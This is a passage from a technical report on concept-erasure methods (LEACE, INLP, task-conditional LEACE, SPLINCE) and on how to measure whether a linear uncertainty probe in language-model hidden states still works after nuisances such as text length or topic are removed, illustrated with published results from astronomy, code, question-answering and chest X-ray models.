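The most complete published example comes from astronomy. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied AION-1, a model that computes hidden states from images and brightness measurements of galaxies. They erased spatial extent (how far a galaxy's light spreads) and measured how well a linear probe could still predict redshift, the stretching of light that indicates distance. Spatial extent corresponds to length here, and redshift corresponds to uncertainty.

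Their check on the eraser shows why the protocol needs three sets. They fitted the eraser and the probes on the same 54,204 galaxies and tested on 13,551 others. On the test galaxies, a linear regression explained 90.3% of the variance in spatial extent before erasure and 0.0% after. The drop to 0.0% was almost guaranteed, because a linear regression trained on the same data used to fit the eraser can only predict a constant.

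The share that a probe trained on other galaxies could recover is roughly the number of dimensions divided by the number of galaxies. Here that is $768/54{,}204$, or about 1.4%, so the erasure was nearly complete.

To get an interval for the fall in score after erasure, one should resample whole topics, since texts on the same topic are not independent, and compute the scores with and without erasure on each resample. At the last stage of AION-1, the $R^2$ for redshift was 0.918 without erasure and 0.865 with it. Resampling the same galaxies for both scores gave a 95% interval of 0.050 to 0.058 for the fall. Treating the two scores as independent would have made that interval more than twice as wide.

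### A new probe or the old one

Retraining the probe on the erased states measures what any linear detector could still read. Applying the original probe to those states would be easier, but it would measure only how much that probe's performance drops.

The two measurements give the same result for a least-squares probe and LEACE if the covariances are exact. In whitened coordinates, LEACE deletes one component of the state, and deleting that component from the probe's weights instead would give the same score. The measurements can differ for logistic or regularised probes, for the mean difference, and for erasers that project orthogonally without whitening.

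A probe trained before erasure can give very different results after LEACE than after orthogonal projection. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, LEACE mapped the state $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2, x_2)$, and the orthogonal projection mapped it to $(0, x_2)$. Suppose an uncertainty label has covariance 0.8 with the first coordinate and 0.2 with the second. A least-squares probe trained on the original states then has weights $(0.3, -0.1)$. On the LEACE states it gives $0.2x_2$, the same as a new probe would. On the projected states it gives $-0.1x_2$, which has the wrong sign, so uncertain texts tend to score lower than certain ones. A new probe would predict uncertainty equally well from either set of states, so the old probe scoring at or below chance is no evidence that the uncertainty is gone.

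### What retention measures

For least-squares probes, one can work out exactly what survives. Let $y$ be the uncertainty label, $z$ the nuisance, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The whitened covariance vectors are

$$a = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, y), \qquad b = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, z) .$$

Whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the best linear prediction of $y$ weights each coordinate by its covariance with $y$. These covariances are the entries of $a$, and the prediction explains a share $\lVert a \rVert^2 / \mathrm{Var}(y)$ of the variance in $y$.

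LEACE deletes the component of the whitened state along $b$. Only the part of $a$ at right angles to $b$ can still contribute, and its squared length is $\lVert a \rVert^2(1 - c^2)$, where $c$ is the cosine between $a$ and $b$. Therefore

$$\frac{R^2_{\text{after}}}{R^2_{\text{before}}} = 1 - c^2, \qquad c = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert} .$$

The cosine $c$ is also the correlation between the best linear predictions of uncertainty and of the nuisance, so one can estimate it before erasing anything by training a probe for each and correlating their outputs on test texts. If the nuisance takes up several directions, $c^2$ is the share of $\lVert a \rVert^2$ that lies in the nuisance subspace.

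The signal vanishes only if $a$ and $b$ are exactly parallel, which will almost never happen in real data. The table shows how slowly AUROC falls as they get closer to parallel, assuming two equally common classes, normally distributed states with the same spread in each class, and an AUROC of 0.95 before erasure.

| Cosine $c$ | Retained share of $R^2$ | AUROC after erasure | Retention (AUROC) |
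|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

In the last row, erasure removed 98% of the explained variance. With 500 uncertain and 500 certain test texts, an AUROC of 0.56 is still more than three standard errors above chance. A paper could therefore truthfully report that uncertainty remained significantly decodable after erasing length, even though nearly all of the original signal overlapped with length. How far the score falls is much more informative than whether it stays above 0.5.

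Retention is less sensitive to labelling errors than AUROC. Lavi and colleagues examined cases that their unanswerability direction had misclassified and found that the dataset's label was wrong in 26% of them. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels in two equally common classes is flipped at random, $A - 0.5$ shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2\varepsilon$ both before and after erasure, so the factor cancels in the ratio. Real labelling errors are probably not random, so the factor will cancel only approximately.

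A high retention can also be misleading when the task is very easy. Take the earlier mixture in which uncertainty shifts the state by a vector of length 1 and text length shifts it by $\sqrt 8$ at right angles, so that the mean difference is about 71 degrees from uncertainty. Whether erasing length matters to a probe depends on how much the states vary within each class:

| Spread within each class, in every direction | AUROC before | AUROC after | Retained share of $R^2$ |
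|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

When the spread is small, even the small shift from uncertainty separates the classes perfectly, so the probe's score barely drops. But the mean difference performs equally badly in both rows. If a trained probe still works after erasure, the states contain information about uncertainty apart from length, but the mean difference computed from the same pairs may still be a poor detector. Anyone planning to use the mean difference as a detector needs separate scores for it before and after erasure.

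### Recomputing consistency after erasure

An affine eraser $r(h) = Ph + t$ acts on a pair in a simple way, because the shift $t$ cancels:

$$r(h_i^+) - r(h_i^-) = P h_i^+ - P h_i^- = P d_i .$$

After erasure, the mean difference is $P\bar d$, and every consistency score can be recomputed from the vectors $Pd_i$ without running the language model again. For sign agreement, the direction should be computed from the probe set's edited differences, and the score from the test set's edited differences.

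Erasing a nuisance can raise or lower the mean pairwise cosine. If the nuisance has the same sign in every pair, erasing it removes part of what the pairs share, and the cosine falls, as in the mixture above. If its sign varies from pair to pair, erasing it removes some of the variation between pairs, and the cosine rises. For example, suppose uncertainty contributes a shared vector of norm 3, and 18 of the 27 units of scatter come from edits that lengthen some texts and shorten others. Erasing text length then raises the cosine from $9/36 = 0.25$ to $9/18 = 0.5$.

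Much can remain in the differences after their common direction is removed, as an experiment on sentiment shows. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 3,536 texts about 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. They subtracted the hidden state for the bad outcome from that for the good one, found the average direction of these differences on 155 events, and projected it out of the differences for 33 other events.

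For tone and audience, each taken as a whole, the average difference on new events had a median cosine of 0.95 to 0.98 with the shared direction, depending on the model. But the direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference. After this direction was removed, a classifier that compared each remaining difference with the average for each tone could still identify the tone, with accuracy 11 to 36 percentage points above the 95th percentile of accuracy with shuffled labels. For audience, the margin was 5 to 33 points.

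Both members of each pair have the same tone, so the classifier must have relied mostly on an interaction, with the shift from bad to good news differing between formal and casual texts. In an uncertainty dataset, the shift from certain to uncertain text could easily differ between topics in the same way.

### Control erasures

Erasing even a random direction removes a little information about uncertainty, so the drop in explained variance after erasing length needs a baseline. One control fits the eraser to shuffled nuisance labels. Because shuffled labels are unrelated to the hidden states, their whitened covariance vector points in a random direction. In $D$ dimensions, its squared cosine with $a$ averages $1/D$, so erasing $r$ such directions leaves, on average, $1 - r/D$ of the explained variance.

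For one direction out of 4,096, this is 0.9998, so the control hardly matters. For nine topic directions in states reduced to 256 dimensions, it is 0.965. In the comparison described earlier, INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a random erasure of the same size would have left only about 0.53.

The results from AION-1 fit this calculation. Immediately after the erasure, the $R^2$ for redshift fell from 0.820 to 0.715, while an eraser fitted to shuffled values of spatial extent gave 0.819. The formula gives the same control value, $0.820 \times (1 - 1/768) = 0.819$. The real eraser left 87% of the explained variance, so the linear predictions of redshift and spatial extent must have had a correlation of about 0.36. Zhang and colleagues used a single shuffle, which is adequate when the control changes so little. With fewer dimensions or more erased directions, repeating the shuffle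 perhaps a hundred times is better, because the real fall can then be compared with the full range of falls from the shuffles.

The other common control removes a random subspace. It tends to be a weaker test than shuffled labels if the eraser does not whiten the states, as an experiment by Du and colleagues illustrates. They averaged the remaining differences for each tone, found the three directions along which these averages varied, and projected them out of the test differences. They did the same for audience. The table shows the share of the tone or audience score that remained, as a range across three models.

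| Three directions removed | Tone | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| fitted to the real labels | 0.46–0.54 | 0.54–0.64 |
| fitted to shuffled labels | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99 |
| random | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Directions fitted to shuffled labels still depend on the data, so they tend to lie where the differences vary most, and those directions probably also contain some information about tone. A random subspace in thousands of dimensions misses nearly all of that information. The shuffled control is therefore safer to report.

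The table also shows that an eraser aimed at a property may leave about half of that property's measured signal on new events. The directions were estimated from only 155 events, so they probably contain some error. The scores combine centroid separation, the consistency of particular contrasts, and decoding. Guessing among four tones is right a quarter of the time, so a ratio of raw decoding accuracies would not reach zero even if erasure were complete. Retention therefore subtracts chance accuracy before dividing.

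Shuffling should preserve the pairing. If the eraser comes from neutral edits, one can randomly flip the sign of each neutral difference, as in the sign-flip test for consistency. Topic is constant within a pair, so one should shuffle its labels between pairs, giving both members of a pair the same label.

### Removing prompt length from a predictor of code correctness

In the closest published test of length, uncertainty means that an answer is likely to be wrong. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming problems to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token. A linear probe then used that state to predict whether the model's first program would pass the tests. The first program passed for 178 of the problems.

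To remove prompt length from the hidden state, Di Cicco regressed each coordinate on the number of prompt tokens and kept the residual, which is the same procedure as oracle LEACE. For each of 50 random splits, Di Cicco fitted a new regression on only the training problems and trained a new probe.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC on new problems |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with length removed | 0.842 |
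| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

The retention is $0.342/0.381$, or about 90%. Length alone predicted success fairly well, but removing it lowered performance by only 0.039 because the hidden state contains other information that makes up for most of the loss. Given only length, three kinds of nonlinear model did no better than the logistic regression, so a curved relationship between length and success is unlikely to explain the remaining signal.

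The test is slightly more lenient than one with ordinary LEACE. Applying the LEACE matrix to the residuals gives the LEACE states, up to a constant, so a linear probe on the residuals can use everything that a probe on the LEACE states can, and sometimes more. Di Cicco reports no control erasure, but removing one length effect from 2,560 coordinates should do little general damage.

More importantly, the signal that survives the removal of length could reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than the model's own uncertainty. The problems ranged from easy to hard, and Di Cicco did not remove difficulty, so a probe that detects hard problems from their wording would still work after length was removed.

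The reported margins of about ±0.01 are for the average over 50 splits of the same 444 problems, so they leave out the variation from sampling different problems. The usual formula for an AUROC with 178 successes and 266 failures gives a margin of about ±0.035 for a new sample. The difference between the first two rows should be more precise than that, since both probes are tested on the same problems.

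Removing length is a much weaker test when length has little to do with the labels. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses correct and incorrect answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.54, and balancing length lowered a correctness probe's performance by 1.3%. The low score of the length-only probe is the main evidence that the correctness probe doesn't rely on length.

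### Why topic also needs a test across topics

Both ferry texts are about a ferry, so topic cannot indicate which one is uncertain. Erasing topic therefore tends to leave an uncertainty probe largely intact. The eraser gives every topic the same mean hidden state, but it does not ensure that missing information shifts the state in the same direction for every topic.

Suppose the data cover only recipes and court cases. Deleting the answer shifts the state by a vector of length 3 in each topic, but the two vectors are at right angles. All other variation has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. After topic erasure, a probe trained on both topics can reach an AUROC of about 0.93 by using the average of the two vectors. A probe trained only on recipes would score 0.5 on court cases. Retention would be close to 1 even though the dataset contains two unrelated directions rather than one.

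Detecting this requires leaving out each topic in turn, fitting the eraser and the probe on the others, and scoring the probe on the topic left out. The AUROC should be computed within that topic, because an eraser fitted on nine topics removes at most eight directions, and the mean state of the tenth topic may differ from theirs along another direction. That difference would shift all of the tenth topic's scores by the same amount, which does not affect the ranking of its own texts.

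Lavi and colleagues saw such shifts between datasets. Their unanswerability direction separated the two classes in each dataset, but the best threshold varied, and classification improved when they kept the direction and chose a new threshold for each dataset. Accuracy at a fixed threshold would not have distinguished a shifted score from a direction that does not generalise.

Sometimes the direction itself does not transfer to other datasets. Cho and colleagues trained probes for correctness on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other question sets. Across eight models, AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.97 on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on the other sets. On HaluEval, a dataset of hallucinated answers, the probes scored below 0.5. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08 with the TruthfulQA direction.

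Correctness was easy to decode in both datasets, but along nearly perpendicular directions. Erasing nuisances within TruthfulQA could not have shown this, no matter how many were erased. Training on several datasets together raised the average transfer to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models, but the three older GPT-2 models improved little. The datasets differ in question format as well as topic, so the directions for different topics within one carefully written dataset may well agree better.

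### Erased information can return in later layers

One can edit saved hidden states and train a probe on them directly, or edit the states while the model is running and probe a later layer. The two procedures can give very different results. In AION-1, Zhang and colleagues applied the eraser to the output of the first of twelve blocks and let the rest of the model run. Immediately after the attention step of the second block, a new probe could read spatial extent almost as well as if nothing had happened:

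| $R^2$ of a new probe | No erasure | Spatial extent erased | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial extent, at the edit | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 |
| Spatial extent, one attention step later | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| Redshift, at the edit | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| Redshift, one attention step later | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| Redshift, after the last block | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

The eraser removed spatial extent only from the average over a galaxy's 585 tokens. Individual tokens could still differ in ways related to spatial extent, and attention can recombine them. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know whether the model rebuilt the old representation or formed a new one.

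The same could happen with text. If we erase length at the last token in layer 10 of a language model, attention in layer 11 can recover it from earlier tokens. An uncertainty probe at layer 20 might then perform well by relying on length. To check an uncertainty direction, we should therefore edit saved states at the layer and token where the direction will be used.

The control matters more in later layers, as the last row of the table also shows. The shuffled eraser lowered the redshift score by only 0.001 at the edited layer but by about 0.01 at the end of the model, probably because later layers received states unlike those from training. Without the control, one would have attributed this part of the loss to spatial extent as well.

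### Checking that the test can fail

High retention is easier to trust once the procedure has been shown to produce low retention when it should. The natural positive control is to erase uncertainty itself and check whether a new uncertainty probe drops to chance on the test set. If it doesn't, the method may also leave much of the information about length or topic in place.

Cho and colleagues did this for correctness with two of the erasers described earlier, and the choice of eraser mattered a great deal:

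| Model | AUROC before | After RLACE | After 32 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3B | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

On GPT-2, the first round of INLP lowered the AUROC on the training data only from 1.00 to 0.94. This is expected, because INLP removes a classifier's weight vector instead of the difference between the class means. If uncertainty were still decodable after someone used INLP to erase length, much of the length signal might remain too. Cho and colleagues point out that the RLACE result does not show that correctness occupies a single dimension, since removing one direction is enough in theory to prevent linear detection of any two-class property.

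Another positive control erases uncertainty inside a running model and checks how its answers change. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They fitted LEACE to the last-layer states of Flan-UL2, using passages that did or did not answer a question, and applied the eraser while the model produced the first token of its reply. The model's F1 score for recognising unanswerable questions, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 50.1 to 31.2. When they also counted cases where any of the three most likely replies acknowledged the missing answer, the score fell from 65.4 to 32.7.

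Since the edit came after the last layer, no later layer could rebuild the information about answerability before the model chose its first word. The share of answerable questions with an exactly correct answer also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the edit did some general damage. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels would help separate that damage from the loss of answerability. The experiment is good evidence that the erased direction affects the model's behavior, but it does not measure how well a new probe could still decode answerability.

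Lavi and colleagues found a similar effect with their mean differences. Adding the unanswerability direction made the models decline to answer in 96% of cases, and removing it made them more likely to answer even when the passage was insufficient. But they chose the layer and token for each direction by how much adding it raised the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The chosen direction may therefore partly control the opening word, like Kazei's direction for "As". To test this, one could erase the direction for opening words described earlier and train a new probe for answerability on the erased states.

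## When uncertainty and the nuisance are correlated in the data

Retention is hard to interpret when uncertain texts also tend to be shorter. The short texts used to fit the eraser are then mostly uncertain, so the direction fitted to length partly reflects uncertainty. Erasing that direction lowers the uncertainty probe's score even if the model represents the two properties separately.

Such associations are common when uncertainty means a likely error, though in that case the longer texts are usually the uncertain ones. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found a hallucination rate of 27% in the shortest fifth of one model's responses and 85% in the longest fifth. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports that long solutions are wrong more often. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. *Revisiting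 Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues that if an uncertainty score and the method for grading answers both depend on length, the AUROC is wrong in a consistent direction, not just noisier.

### Two sources of the nuisance direction

Let $y$ be 1 for uncertain texts and 0 for certain ones, and let $z$ be 1 for short texts and 0 for long ones. The strength of the association is

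$$\beta = \Pr(y = 1 \mid z = 1) - \Pr(y = 1 \mid z = 0) .$$

He et al. worked out how this association affects concept erasure. They study privacy, so they refer to a "task" label to keep and a "sensitive attribute" to hide. In this report, uncertainty corresponds to the task and the nuisance to the sensitive attribute. All their experiments used images.

LEACE erases the direction $\mathrm{Cov}(h, z)$. The law of total covariance splits this vector into two parts:

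$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, z) = \underbrace{(1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1}_{\text{found within the classes}} + \underbrace{q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)}_{\text{carried by uncertainty}} .$$

Here $q$ is the share of uncertain texts. Among uncertain texts only, $c_1$ is the covariance between hidden state and length, $\rho_1$ is the share that are short, and $\mu_1$ is the mean hidden state. $c_0$, $\rho_0$ and $\mu_0$ are the same quantities for certain texts. In paired data, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the mean difference $\bar d$, so the part due to uncertainty points along $\bar d$, the direction whose validity we are testing.

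A single score's correlation with a nuisance can be split in the same way, and the proportions vary between datasets. *The First Token Knows* (2026) examined a confidence score computed from the first token of an answer. On PopQA, the score's correlation with answer length was −0.13 to −0.16 in three models, but only −0.02 to −0.04 after removing the linear effect of correctness from both score and length. Nearly all of the correlation came from wrong answers being both longer and less confident. On TriviaQA, correlations of −0.23 and −0.25 in two of the models shrank only to −0.18 and −0.17, so correctness did not explain most of the relationship with length.

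As an extreme case, suppose someone tags some of the texts' records at random, choosing uncertain texts slightly more often, and leaves the texts themselves unchanged. The tag doesn't affect the hidden states, so $c_0$ and $c_1$ are zero and the whole covariance is the part carried by uncertainty, which lies along $\mu_1 - \mu_0$. With enough data, LEACE would remove all linearly readable uncertainty to erase the tag. Erasing a nuisance that the model barely represents can therefore remove more of the uncertainty signal than erasing one that it represents strongly.

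For a less extreme example, suppose that half the texts are uncertain and that 80% of the uncertain texts are short, compared with 20% of the certain ones. The association $\beta$ is then 0.6. Uncertainty shifts the hidden state by 1.75 along the first coordinate, shortness shifts it by 1.75 along the second, and each coordinate also has independent noise with standard deviation 1. The two parts of the covariance are

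$$\underbrace{(0,\; 0.28)}_{\text{within the classes}} + \underbrace{(0.26,\; 0.16)}_{\text{carried by uncertainty}} = (0.26,\; 0.44) .$$

The sum is about 31 degrees from the true length direction. After LEACE erases it, every linear score is a multiple of $x_1 - 0.6x_2$ plus a constant. The table gives the average of this score for each combination of labels, as a multiple of the original shift of 1.75.

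| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0 | −0.6 |
| Uncertain | 1 | 0.4 |

Short texts average $0.8 \times 0.4 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.2$, and long texts also average 0.2, as LEACE guarantees. Within each class, however, short texts score 0.6 lower than long ones. A linear probe would have treated shortness as a sign of uncertainty before erasure, but now shortness makes a text look more certain.

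### A conflict that no eraser can avoid

He and colleagues prove that this conflict extends beyond LEACE. If the uncertainty and nuisance labels are associated, any representation that is linearly guarded against the nuisance overall and keeps a linear uncertainty signal must leave the nuisance linearly readable within at least one uncertainty class.

The proof takes any linear score and supposes that it reveals nothing about length within either class. Short and long certain texts then have the same average score, $m_0$, and short and long uncertain texts have the same average, $m_1$. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of short texts that are uncertain and $\pi_0$ the share of long ones. The average score is $m_0 + \pi_1(m_1 - m_0)$ for short texts and $m_0 + \pi_0(m_1 - m_0)$ for long texts, and the difference between them is

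$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0) = \beta\,(m_1 - m_0) .$$

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since $\beta$ is not zero, $m_1$ must equal $m_0$, so the score has the same average for uncertain and certain texts. A score that separates the classes on average must therefore have different averages for short and long texts in at least one class.

A stronger eraser doesn't help, because the same argument works for whole distributions instead of averages. If states are independent of length overall but still contain information about uncertainty, they must also contain information about length within a class.

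When $\beta$ is zero, the conflict disappears, but ordinary LEACE can still leave length readable within a class. LEACE removes only one direction for a two-valued nuisance, and length may shift uncertain texts in a different direction than it shifts certain texts.

Before LEACE, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found this problem with INLP in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. The more strongly the nuisance was associated with the main task, the more of the task's features INLP removed, until the task classifier did no better than chance. They also proved that the classifier INLP trains for the nuisance may use features of the main task even when it could reach 100% accuracy without them. Projecting out that classifier's weights can make a task classifier depend on the nuisance when it had not before.

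### Which comparisons lose accuracy

AUROC compares every uncertain text with every certain one, and the association affects these comparisons differently. He and colleagues derive a formula for the case where scores are normally distributed with the same variance in all four combinations of labels. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between uncertain and certain texts of the same length group, in standard deviations, and suppose it is equal in both groups. After erasure,

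$$\text{AUROC} = \begin{cases} \Phi\bigl(\Delta/\sqrt2\bigr) & \text{same length group} \\ \Phi\bigl((1-\beta)\,\Delta/\sqrt2\bigr) & \text{uncertain text short, certain text long} \\ \Phi\bigl((1+\beta)\,\Delta/\sqrt2\bigr) & \text{uncertain text long, certain text short,} \end{cases}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. In the second case, the comparison follows the association, and in the third, it runs against it.

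In the example, the noise in $x_1 - 0.6x_2$ has a standard deviation of 1.17, so $\Delta$ is $1.75/1.17 = 1.5$. With $\beta = 0.6$, the three values are 0.86, 0.66 and 0.96. The loss falls mostly on comparisons that follow the association, which are by far the most common when the texts differ in length:

| | Same length group | Follows the association | Runs against it | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
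| Share of comparisons | 32% | 64% | 4% | 100% |
| AUROC, new probe on unedited states | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, new probe after LEACE | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

The first coordinate does not respond to length at all, and it alone separates uncertain from certain texts with an AUROC of 0.89. Retention is still only about 57%, which would wrongly suggest that over 40% of the signal came from length. A control erasure fitted to shuffled length labels would not reveal the mistake, because shuffling also breaks the association between length and uncertainty, so the control would remove almost nothing.

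One precaution that requires no eraser is to compare only texts with the same value of the nuisance. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* does this for question difficulty by comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, so that a probe cannot succeed by recognising hard questions. When the comparison was across questions, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty. But those early states could still separate two answers to the same question.

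### Erasing the nuisance within each class

He et al. propose task-conditional LEACE, which removes only the part of the nuisance direction found within the classes. It replaces the length label with two labels. The first is a certain text's length minus the average length of the certain texts, and is zero for every uncertain text. The second is defined the same way with the classes swapped. Applying ordinary LEACE to these two labels removes $c_0$ and $c_1$, so it erases at most two dimensions.

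Fitting this eraser requires an uncertainty label and a nuisance label for every text. Once fitted, it applies the same edit to every hidden state, so new texts don't need an uncertainty label.

In the example, $c_0$ and $c_1$ both lie along the second coordinate. Task-conditional LEACE removes that coordinate, and a new probe scores 0.89 in every kind of comparison, which is a retention of 94%. On test texts where length and uncertainty are unrelated, the probe would still score 0.89, compared with 0.83 after ordinary LEACE and 0.86 with no erasure.

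Retention can still be low after task-conditional LEACE if the effects of length and uncertainty overlap in the hidden states themselves, which is the overlap retention is supposed to measure.

A probe for length will still beat chance on the edited states, because uncertainty predicts length. Knowing only which texts are uncertain gives an AUROC of $0.5 + |\beta|/2$ for length, or 0.80 in the example. Checking that the erasure worked therefore requires testing the length probe separately on the certain texts and on the uncertain ones.

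For the ferry data, the neutral edits described earlier do half of this. They leave the question answerable, so an eraser fitted to them removes $c_0$, but it may miss an effect of length that occurs only in passages without the answer.

Task-conditional LEACE needs enough texts in all four combinations of labels. Its error on new texts follows the earlier formula, applied to the number of texts in one class and the share of them that are short. In the example, 1,000 of 2,000 texts would be certain, and 200 of those would be short. Estimation error would leave a squared gap among the certain texts about three times as large as the one left by an ordinary eraser fitted to all 2,000.

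### Preserving the covariance with uncertainty

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, take a different approach. Their method, SPLINCE, erases the nuisance overall, as LEACE does, but adds a requirement about the label one wants to keep:

$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, z) = 0, \qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(h, y) .$$

Among the edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE chooses the one that changes the hidden states least on average.

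This does not help the retention test. Holstege and colleagues prove that linear classifiers trained without a penalty on large weights make the same predictions after any two projections that send the same directions to zero. LEACE and SPLINCE send the same directions to zero, so a new probe in the example would score 0.74 after either.

If a mean difference is unchanged after SPLINCE, that is also no evidence that it represents uncertainty. SPLINCE preserves $\mathrm{Cov}(h, y)$, which is proportional to $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ for a two-valued label, so the mean difference is always the same before and after the edit. In the example, it is $(1.75, 1.05)$ both times, even though the second component is entirely due to length.

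SPLINCE is more useful when the classifier is trained with a penalty on large weights, or when the layer that reads the edited states keeps its original weights. Holstege and colleagues removed gender while preserving a profession label, and removed language while preserving a toxicity label, then trained penalised classifiers. SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE on test data without an association between the removed and preserved attributes grew as that association became stronger in the training data.

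They also edited the last layer of Llama models that had to continue sentences about people in various professions. They wanted to remove gender stereotypes, such as the association of plumbers with men, but keep factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in a profession's factual-gender score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7 before erasure, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. Both methods greatly reduced the effect of the stereotype, but SPLINCE also made the effect of factual gender stronger than in the original model.

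The conflict proved by He and colleagues applies fully to SPLINCE, because SPLINCE guards the nuisance overall and keeps the uncertainty signal. It also applies to the method in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, which trains a transformation to reduce the overlap between two concepts before erasing one of them. The transformation raised accuracy for the worst-performing combination of labels by an average of 21.89 points, with similar leakage. But if the final states are linearly guarded overall and the labels are associated, any linear signal for the remaining concept still comes with leakage inside a class.

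### Results on faces and chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested the two versions of LEACE on CelebA, a collection of face photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". They analysed 85 pairs of labels with associations between 0 and 0.68, using hidden states from four image models.

Ordinary LEACE lowered the task probe's AUROC most where the association was strongest. In the top third of label pairs, the loss was 0.031 to 0.039 on comparisons between images with different nuisance labels. Task-conditional LEACE avoided about two thirds of this loss. It performed almost the same as ordinary LEACE in the middle third and slightly worse in the bottom third, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

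Using only measurements from before erasure, the AUROC formula explained 92% to 96% of the variation in the loss across the 85 pairs, depending on the image model. One can therefore estimate, before applying ordinary LEACE, how much signal it will remove.

The second test used 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the nuisance was the presence of a chest tube. The lung was collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one, so $\beta$ was 0.77. The table shows results on new patients, using hidden states from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

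| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube within each diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

For the linear probe, retention was 57% after LEACE and 90% after task-conditional LEACE. LEACE again reduced performance mostly on comparisons that follow the association. The AUROC for telling a collapsed lung with a tube from an image with neither fell from about 0.95 to 0.61, but only from 0.89 to 0.81 for a collapsed lung without a tube. The neural network lost very little, so the states still contained most of the information about the diagnosis, but a linear probe could no longer read it.

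Neither eraser brought the tube probe down to 0.5 on new patients. This was partly estimation error, because the fitting data contained only about 100 images with a tube and no collapsed lung, too few to accurately estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues included the test images in the fitting data, the tube probe scored 0.50 and 0.48 within the two diagnoses after task-conditional LEACE, but 0.56 and 0.53 after LEACE. As the proof predicts, some leakage remained after LEACE.

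They also used a regression on the true tube label to subtract the effect of the tube, which is the same procedure as oracle LEACE. Within each diagnosis, a neural network could then detect the tube better than it could from the unedited states, with AUROC 0.07 to 0.14 higher across three image models. The regression attributes part of the effect of the diagnosis to the tube, so subtracting the estimated effect adds a new difference between images with and without a tube.

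Di Cicco used this kind of regression to remove prompt length from a predictor of code correctness. Length was associated with correctness, so some of the drop in AUROC may have come from removing real signal about correctness. The direct comparisons of the two erasers all use images, so it is still unknown how large such losses typically are for uncertainty in language models.

### When every uncertain text is the shorter one

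In each ferry pair, the uncertain member is shorter. If $z$ marks the shorter member of each pair, it is identical to $y$. $z$ is then constant within each class, so $c_0$ and $c_1$ are zero and $\mathrm{Cov}(h, z)$ equals $\mathrm{Cov}(h, y)$.

Each eraser's outcome is fixed in advance, regardless of how the model represents uncertainty or length. The proof in *LEACE* implies that any affine edit that guards length then also guards uncertainty, so retention is 0%. Task-conditional LEACE finds no length signal within the classes and leaves the states unchanged, so retention is 100%. SPLINCE has no solution, because it would have to both send a vector to zero and preserve it.

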